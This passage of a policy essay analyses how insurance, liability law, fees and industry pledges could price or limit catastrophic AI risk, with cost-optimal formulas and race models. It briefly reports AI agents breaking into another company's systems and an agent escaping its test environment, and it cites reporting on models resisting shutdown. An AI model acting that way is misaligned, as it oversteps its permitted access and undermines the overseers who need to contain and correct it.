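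The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found that AI violates three of the nine criteria and raises serious difficulties on five more. Allen consistently names two of the violated criteria, the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Either would be reasonable. Losses and claims from AI systems that confidently produce false content range from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline's chatbot to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

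A verdict on AI as a whole hides large differences between harms.

| Condition | Data breach | Mass-casualty attack helped by a model | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculable frequency | Yes, from past claims, though AI is changing the rate | No | No |
| Affordable maximum loss | Yes, for one firm | Only for a small part of the loss | No |
| Independent claims | Weakly, if many firms use one model | No | No |
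| Limited moral hazard | Partly | Poorly | Insurance has no effect |

Insurers already cover data breaches, and several large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them years of loss data for setting prices. AI makes that data a weaker guide to future losses. Allen cites an estimate by the broker Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A flaw in one widely used model could also cause breaches at thousands of companies on the same day.

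A mass-casualty attack fails the frequency condition because it depends on an attacker's choices, which structural engineers also decline to model. The attacker's intent does not by itself rule out cover, because a stranger's crime is still an accident from the developer's point of view. The size of the loss is a problem only for full cover. An insurer can sell a $50 million policy against a $1 trillion loss, but the developer then pays a premium on only 0.005% of it. Moral hazard is hard to control because developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, so underwriters cannot examine them.

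Insurance cannot cover any part of the loss from extinction, because no insurer would be left to pay a claim and no one would be left to collect it.

### AI cover in 2026

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies whose wording predates AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). Insurers now want to choose which of these risks to keep.

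Optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard American policy forms in January 2026. One removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability cover, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. According to Allen, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

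These filings overstate how far insurers have retreated, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the ones it filed. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers it would recommend that its clients leave any insurer that imposed AI exclusions.

Specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any large neural network.

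Frontier developers can buy more cover, but still very little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At $10 million a death, that would compensate for at most 30 deaths. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

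Anthropic similarly warns in the registration statement for its stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive sets money aside for claims but does not provide an outsider's judgment of the risk.

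### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers also refused to cover commercial nuclear power at any price that utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover for an accident. Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry together pays about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. At $10 million a death, the two private layers would compensate for about 1,350 deaths.

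Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, proposes a similar regime for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable, so that victims need not prove fault, and exclusively liable, so that nobody else in the supply chain pays. He would also cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance for it.

The cap is the contested part, because a developer that would pay for only part of the harm has less reason to prevent it. Under the exponential formula, a developer that can lose at most L aims for a failure probability of k·r/L instead of k·r/H. The table uses the invented values from earlier, with k at $100 million, r at 1 and a loss of $1 trillion.

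| Most the developer can lose | Failure probability it chooses, per year | Saved on safeguards | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (the full loss) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | $100 million |
| $200 billion | 1 in 2,000 | $160 million | $500 million |
| $13.5 billion | 1 in 135 | $430 million | $7.4 billion |

Trout replies that liability is already capped in practice, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to insure up to it, developers have more at stake than they would without the law. He adds that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

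The first argument is sound, but it depends on the amount of the cap. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as showing about $131 billion on hand. Capping its liability at the nuclear figure of $13.5 billion would cut what it stands to lose by about 90%, so lawmakers would weaken the incentive to take care if they copied the American amounts for AI.

The second argument is weaker. In the table, raising the cap from $200 billion to the full loss adds $160 million of spending and prevents $400 million of expected harm a year. Trout's argument would hold if further safeguards hardly lowered the risk, but then less development may be the right response, because the remaining question is whether the model is worth its risk.

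In the nuclear industry, the pressure on operators to be careful seems to have come from inspections rather than premiums. The government charged an indemnity fee for each plant in proportion to its maximum power, and Trout concedes that this cannot have encouraged any care beyond the choice of plant size. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on third-party nuclear liability cover, sends specialist engineers into plants. Members of the utilities' own mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

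Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. Allen summarises a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have financed ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risk to do better because they would have to pool their capital. With compulsory cover and little competition, customers could not leave a strict insurer for a lax one. This is plausible, but almost the only evidence for it is nuclear power.

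*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would set standards and review incidents with the frontier companies' own money at stake. Kvist co-founded a company that sells AI insurance. A related scheme described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI firms share any liability that one of them could not pay. Both would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, as the industry layer does for reactor operators.

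Allen doubts that the nuclear model transfers well to AI. About a hundred American reactors are at known sites under one regulator, and an accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. He prefers federal reinsurance modeled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. This reinsurance would pay only for certified catastrophes, and only for losses above an amount that the industry bears itself. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, similarly combines compulsory private cover, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Allen's objection to the nuclear model applies mainly to business losses. For a mass-casualty attack, a law could make a handful of developers liable, and proving which model the attacker used would be harder.

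### Strict liability for developers

The Trump administration is relying on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider liability law more effective. Legal experts told her that few precedents establish who pays for damage by an AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

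In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for an event that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The thresholds also apply to the total harm over any 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and able to cause harm on that scale. Developers could not pass the liability to customers by contract or argue in their defence that the model acted on its own. A developer that releases its model's weights would stay liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

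Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove a defect in a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if the attacker consulted several models and a library. The rule for released weights would discourage publication, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that anyone can copy. People who value open models will see this as a drawback, though it may be the rule's purpose for someone worried about irreversible release.

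The institute's summary of the bill includes neither a cap on liability nor a duty to insure, so the deterrent is limited by what the developer can pay. With $131 billion, Anthropic could compensate for about 13,000 deaths at $10 million each. Shareholders could lose more than the cash, because investors expect the company to be worth over $1 trillion, but the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe, before any court made an award. Strict liability could give a large developer something close to the right incentive for harms between the bill's threshold and roughly what the developer could pay, but it would leave out most of the loss from an attack that killed millions.

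### Paying before the catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for uninsurable harms while they still can. When a developer's carelessness causes a small harm that signals a risk of a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million a year, and also cause ten minor incidents a year. Adding $10 million to each award would make the developer pay the full expected cost.

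Trout raises four objections in a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). The damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, and small harms that signal a catastrophe may be hard to find. Juries' estimates of how closely those harms are connected to a catastrophe would vary wildly. Developers might also respond to the unpredictable threat by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer models. The second objection is the most serious, because nobody has an established way to extrapolate from small AI incidents to catastrophes. If the connection is weak, a developer could also stop the small incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

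Catastrophe bonds are another way to collect money before a catastrophe, and *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) recommends them for extreme AI risks. Investors buy the bonds, earn extra interest, and lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. The extra interest also gives an estimate of P. If investors accept 2% a year more than on a safe bond, they probably think the chance of losing everything is at most 2% a year. The interest could therefore show that investors feared a 1 in 50 risk when a developer claimed 1 in a million. It could not confirm a risk of 1 in a million, because the extra interest for such a small risk would be negligible compared with what investors charge for uncertainty. The risk of extinction would not affect the price, since investors would lose everything whether or not they held the bond.

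### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes a compulsory government programme. Every developer that trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Because a developer would gain by understating the risk, the agency could leave out that developer's answers when setting its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

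Economically, this is a tax on expected harm. It needs no private insurer, and because developers pay in advance, it works even for disasters that nobody could compensate afterwards. Trout notes that governments could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe either.

Even experts who answer honestly are limited by what they know, and their estimates of extinction risk differ enormously. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing. Two developers with equally large models but very different safeguards would then pay the same, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. The fee would reward safeguards only if the agency adjusted it for each developer.

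The fee may also be more than a developer can pay. Even if the probability of extinction is only 1 in a million a year, a fee equal to the expected cost would be $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. Supporters can reply that a company that cannot pay for the risk it imposes should not impose it. But developers do not collect the full benefit their models bring to others, so charging them for all the harm would stop some development that is worthwhile overall.

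Any public backstop can also make developers less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the term charity hazard for people's tendency to take less care and want less insurance when they expect government help. For frontier AI, this requires a disaster large enough for an emergency response and an industry that the government considers too important to let fail. Trout argues that the expectation exists with or without a formal programme, because no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster. A programme that charges for help is better than one that gives it free, provided the fee depends on the developer's behaviour.

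### An optimum without a market price

The formula P* = k·r/H does not require an insurer. It requires only a finite loss and an estimate of how spending changes P, whereas insurability depends on an insurer's capital, information and mix of policies. Van Dantzig calculated the best dike height for South Holland without a market price for the flood. A government could calculate a reliability target in the same way for a mass-casualty attack that no insurer would cover.

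When insurers will not cover a harm, the government loses a check on its inputs. An insurer that underestimates P eventually loses money, but an official or surveyed expert who makes the same mistake may never find out. This check is less useful for rare catastrophes than for house fires, because insurers also lack data on catastrophes. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, most answers about AI risk were based on opinion instead of data. Still, a developer that has to persuade a sceptical insurer must at least show its evidence to someone who stands to lose money.

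The developer's own incentives cannot replace that check. With k at $100 million and r at 1, the cost-optimal target for a loss of $80 quadrillion is 1 in 800 million a year. A company that can lose at most $131 billion would choose about 1 in 1,300, which is about 600,000 times laxer. Its executives and staff would also die, which gives them a motive that the company's accounts leave out, but each of them would be counting only a few of the eight billion lives lost. Neither a premium nor the threat of a lawsuit would bring the company to the public optimum, so a regulator would have to impose the target directly.

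## Safeguards that cost a developer ground to its competitors

No regulator sets a failure probability for frontier models, so each developer sets its own. A developer weighs different costs than the writers of a building code do, because it bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe and may lose customers to rivals by being careful. Builders seldom lose customers this way, since the code also binds their competitors and a theatre must meet the code wherever it is built.

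### The private optimum

Let m be the business that a developer loses to rivals each time it divides its failure probability by e, in present value. It might lose customers whose harmless requests the safeguards refuse, or release a model later than a competitor does. Let s be the share of the failure cost H that the developer itself would bear. After n such cuts to a starting probability P0, its total cost is

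n·(k + m) + s·H·P/r, where P = P0·exp(−n)

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the private optimum:

P = (k + m)·r/(s·H)

Society's optimum is still k·r/H. When business moves from one company to another, the first company's loss is the second's gain, so m cancels out of society's total. If a refusal leaves a customer with no service at all, there is a net loss, which belongs in k.

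The private optimum is (1 + m/k)/s times as high as the social one, or 500 times as high if m is four times k and s is 1%. With the invented values used earlier (k of $100 million, r of 1 and H of $1 trillion), society's target is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer's is 1 in 20. The developer spends about $620 million less on safeguards than society's target would require, and the expected harm rises from $100 million to $50 billion a year.

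Liability raises s but doesn't change m. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still choose a probability of harm five times too high, and to correct this a court would have to charge it five times the harm. A rule that made every competitor adopt the same safeguard would remove the effect of m, but the factor of 100 from s would remain unless the rule also set the reliability target.

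Safeguards can also gain a developer business, if safety attracts customers and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This probably works for practices that are cheap and easy to see. But to bring a developer with an s of 1% to society's optimum, the extra business and recruits would have to cover 99% of the cost of every further step.

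### Leakage to less careful rivals

A safeguard may also move harm instead of preventing it. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, and customers who leave a careful company take their money to one that may spend it on a more dangerous model. Let q be the share of the prevented harm that reappears elsewhere. The total probability of a catastrophe is then

(1 − q)·P + q·P0

and the best target for society, when only one developer takes precautions, becomes k·r/((1 − q)·H). The table uses the same values as before and a P0 of 1 in 100.

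| Share of harm that moves elsewhere | Best target for the careful developer | Total probability per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 | $5.1 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 110 | $9.1 billion |

Leakage acts like irreducible risk, because the total can never fall below q·P0.

Safeguards can be worth their cost even if leakage moves most of the harm elsewhere. With q at 90%, the developer's safeguards still prevent about $900 million of harm a year at a one-time cost of $230 million. With these numbers, its first step is worth taking unless more than 99% of the harm moves elsewhere. The safeguards would increase total harm if q were above 1, which could happen if customers left for a much more careless rival.

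The size of q depends on the kind of harm. It may be close to 1 for misuse by an attacker who can download a comparable model without safeguards. It is close to zero for an accident inside a developer's own training run, apart from the effect of customers moving to competitors.

Leakage and lost business also compound each other. If m were four times k and q were 90%, even a developer that counted the entire $1 trillion as its own loss would choose a probability of 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high as a code writer's target.

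### What the companies say about their rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in the third version, released on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on the actions of many developers, and the copy of the policy online in August 2026 contains the same passage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise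 to pause dangerous AI development*).

In its new policy, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself separately from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The industry list is roughly what a safety code would require, and the other is what one company will do alone, so the gap between them is a rough sign of how far the private optimum is from the social one.

Google DeepMind makes the point about leakage in its September 2025 framework, writing that its safeguards reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). By the formula above, this is too strong, since one company's safeguards still do some good if q is below 1.

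These statements are partly self-serving, since a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its rivals. But the companies' staff describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

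Some companies have also accepted losing ground to competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Neither company has said how much it lost. If the delay cost Anthropic 1% of its yearly revenue, the loss would be about $670 million, but nobody can say how much the delay reduced the risk, so this figure does not give a value for m.

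### Marginal risk and moving baselines

OpenAI accounts for its competitors through marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It commits to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

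A model's added risk then depends on the baseline used to measure it. In the frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. The first two baselines are fixed, but Meta's changes as competitors release more capable models, because a model can hardly enable something uniquely once a rival's model can do the same.

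A baseline that moves with the market lets the accepted risk rise in two ways. First, each release can raise the baseline for the next. If every developer accepts releases up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, 24 releases that each use the full allowance raise the accepted risk about tenfold. Second, small additions can accumulate across models. If 50 models each add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add 1 in 2,000.

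Measuring marginal risk also creates an attribution problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models, withdrawing only one would not reduce the danger, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents the first kind of drift, as long as the company keeps it. Two developers that kept such a promise would never lead each other to weaken their safeguards. But one careless developer that hadn't made the promise could pull both down to just above its own level of protection.

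The case for judging a single decision by its marginal risk is still good. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, a refusal burdens legitimate users and protects nobody. A developer that ignored this would spend money on safeguards with no effect, which a cost-optimal target would also rule out. A strict absolute limit could make things worse by driving a careful company out of the market and leaving its customers to a careless one.

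A marginal-risk clause relies on an estimate of q made by the company, which saves money if q is high. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on whether q is 90% or 100%, and outsiders would need the company's evidence to check the estimate. It would be better to measure every model against a fixed baseline and use the marginal comparison only to decide how to respond, so that regulators could at least see the total increase in risk.

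### Models of a race

The private optimum takes m as given. In models of a race, m arises because each developer's loss depends on what the others do.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random from a range of width D, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its progress is its ability minus its level of safety. The team with the most progress wins, and its level of safety is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by a rival is worth 1 − E, where E is the enmity between the teams.

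Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. Each of the n teams then wins one time in n, and extra safety benefits a team only when it wins. Extra safety also lowers the team's chance of winning, by an amount inversely proportional to D, and a team that loses instead of winning is worse off by E times the safety level. The two effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of D/(n·E). If that is greater than 1, every team chooses 1.

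If all abilities are public, the leading team can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by E. When E is 1, a leader that took more care than that would lose to a runner-up that took none. The table gives the chance of disaster when D is 1.

| Teams | Enmity E | Nobody knows the abilities | Everybody knows the abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
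| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect. Surprisingly, information raises it too, because a team that knows it is in a close race cuts its precautions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. He admitted that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the model of the race, showing that the race is close makes it more dangerous. But that model has no agreements in it, and rivals who want to agree on a limit need some way to see whether the others keep to it. Publishing the scores is a good idea if a limit follows, but possibly a bad one otherwise.

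The percentages themselves mean little because they come from a hypothetical race that happens once and gives the winner everything. Actual developers release several models a year and share a market. A company that can earn good money in second place has less reason to gamble.

Other models assume that higher performance brings more risk. In a simple version, two developers divide a yearly profit V in proportion to the performance of their AI models. Each unit of performance adds z to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which would cost the responsible developer L. Each developer raises performance until the extra profit equals the extra expected loss, at a performance of V/(4·L·z). Each developer therefore accepts a yearly risk of z times this, or V/(4L).

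The risk does not depend on z. If researchers find a technique that halves the risk of each unit of performance, both developers double their performance, so users get better models but the risk stays the same. With V at $10 billion and L at $131 billion, the amount Anthropic could lose, each developer accepts a risk of 1.9% a year.

This result holds only if caution is what limits performance. If computing power or the supply of researchers limits it instead, developers cannot use the added safety to increase performance, and halving z halves the risk. Frontier models probably fall somewhere in between, and the effect may differ by safeguard. If a filter makes it acceptable to release a stronger model, developers will probably release one.

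### Required safeguards and smaller developers

A law that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but it can also reduce competition. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for a law "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article).

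The arithmetic supports his argument. If evaluators, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million.

A cost-optimal rule would spare most of the models he has in mind. If a customised model for sorting invoices could not cause a catastrophe, it would already be safer than the optimum and would need no extra safeguards. But the rule would not justify exempting small companies, because a small company with a dangerous model imposes the same expected loss as a large company with the same model. Building codes, similarly, apply regardless of the builder's wealth. California's SB 53 does base some of its requirements on company size. It requires large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish a safety framework.

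Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a harder problem because they cannot use some safeguards, such as monitoring users. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. A single limit on expected harm would therefore be stricter for an open model than for a closed model of the same ability. The stricter limit is justified if open weights really do increase exposure. But an open-weight developer collects very little of the value it creates, so a fixed cost may stop it from releasing a model whose benefits to others are well worth the risk. Funding its testing with public money would be better than lowering the standard.

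The race models give a reason to let small developers fail. In the performance model, total risk is 6.1% a year with five developers and 3.8% with two. This assumes that the profit V stays the same, and the advantage would disappear if having fewer competitors let the two survivors earn 60% more between them. Having fewer developers would also raise prices and give more power to those that remain.

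Who sets the pace matters for the same reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. An equal delay for every developer leaves their order unchanged, which benefits the leader. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to write the rule, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one.

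### The pledges of 2026

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei had started it with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

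On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

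The companies asked for more on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on the pace of progress, which might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. It argued that shared standards would let progress continue without putting cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Mint's *People must remain in control of future*). Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

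None of these proposals was law by early December, and the accord is voluntary. The closest thing to a binding rule is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Because each developer writes its own framework, the law holds a company only to its private optimum and lets it adopt a laxer framework later. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a document to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

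A voluntary agreement can hold without a law if each company expects to lose more from a return to racing than it would gain by cheating. That requires the others to notice the cheating. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Evaluators embedded in the labs could change this, though Mowshowitz reports that labs have so far given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Even good monitoring would not keep a company in the agreement if it believed its next model would decide the race, because it would expect no later competition in which cheating could hurt it.

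Leakage can also occur across borders. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and an American law would not bind a Chinese company whose model anyone can download. If half of the prevented harm moved abroad, perfect compliance in the United States would cut the risk in the earlier example only from 1 in 100 a year to about 1 in 200.

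## Severity tiers in company frameworks and laws

A law that bound every developer would have to define the harm it covers and the amount of risk it accepts. A structural code does both with a consequence class. EN 1990's highest class has a one-year reliability index (β) of 5.2, or a failure probability of about 1 in 10 million. Companies and legislators have also sorted AI models and harms into tiers. Most of these tiers pair an ability with a list of safeguards, and none of the main ones includes an accepted probability.

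### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition in the 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also mentioned existential risk, which the 2025 definition leaves out.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm, and sets two capability thresholds for each.

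| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or makes a weapon without human help |
| Cyber | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
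| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of safeguards.

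OpenAI's High and Critical tiers are only partly degrees of severity. OpenAI calls a model High if it significantly increases an existing path to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a path with no precedent. In biology, OpenAI expects a High model to make attacks with known weapons more frequent, whereas a Critical one could lead to a new agent that kills millions. In the cost-optimal formula, reaching High mainly raises P, and reaching Critical also raises H. The thresholds for AI research aren't tied to a specific harm, but reflect OpenAI's concern that new dangers would arrive faster than people could deal with them.

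### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, dates from April 2026. Its main tier consists of critical capability levels. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a model at these levels "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigations.

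In Google's September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's depends on how much harm it would add. Expected harm is H·P, so Google's wording comes closest to the quantity a code writer works with, though it gives no figure for "severe scale".

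Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and that it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable. Consequence classes are also based on proportionality to severity. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels, a tier below its critical capability levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts this as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment with little external accountability.

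Anthropic's first policy was more like a building code. According to GovAI, it matched each capability level with an AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and it included the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, moves its notes on the safety levels to an appendix. The main text contains recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review.

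Anthropic still has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, but it has none for cyber, according to Anterola and colleagues. Version 2.2 of its policy left the cyber threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. A company with no cyber threshold can still test for cyber ability and add safeguards, but it has not said in advance when it would have to.

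Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihood in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that one of its models has a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from such a model. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 5%, the remaining risk is at most 2%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the remaining risk is at most 1 in 2,500. A reader cannot tell which Anthropic means. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

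### Harm definitions in law

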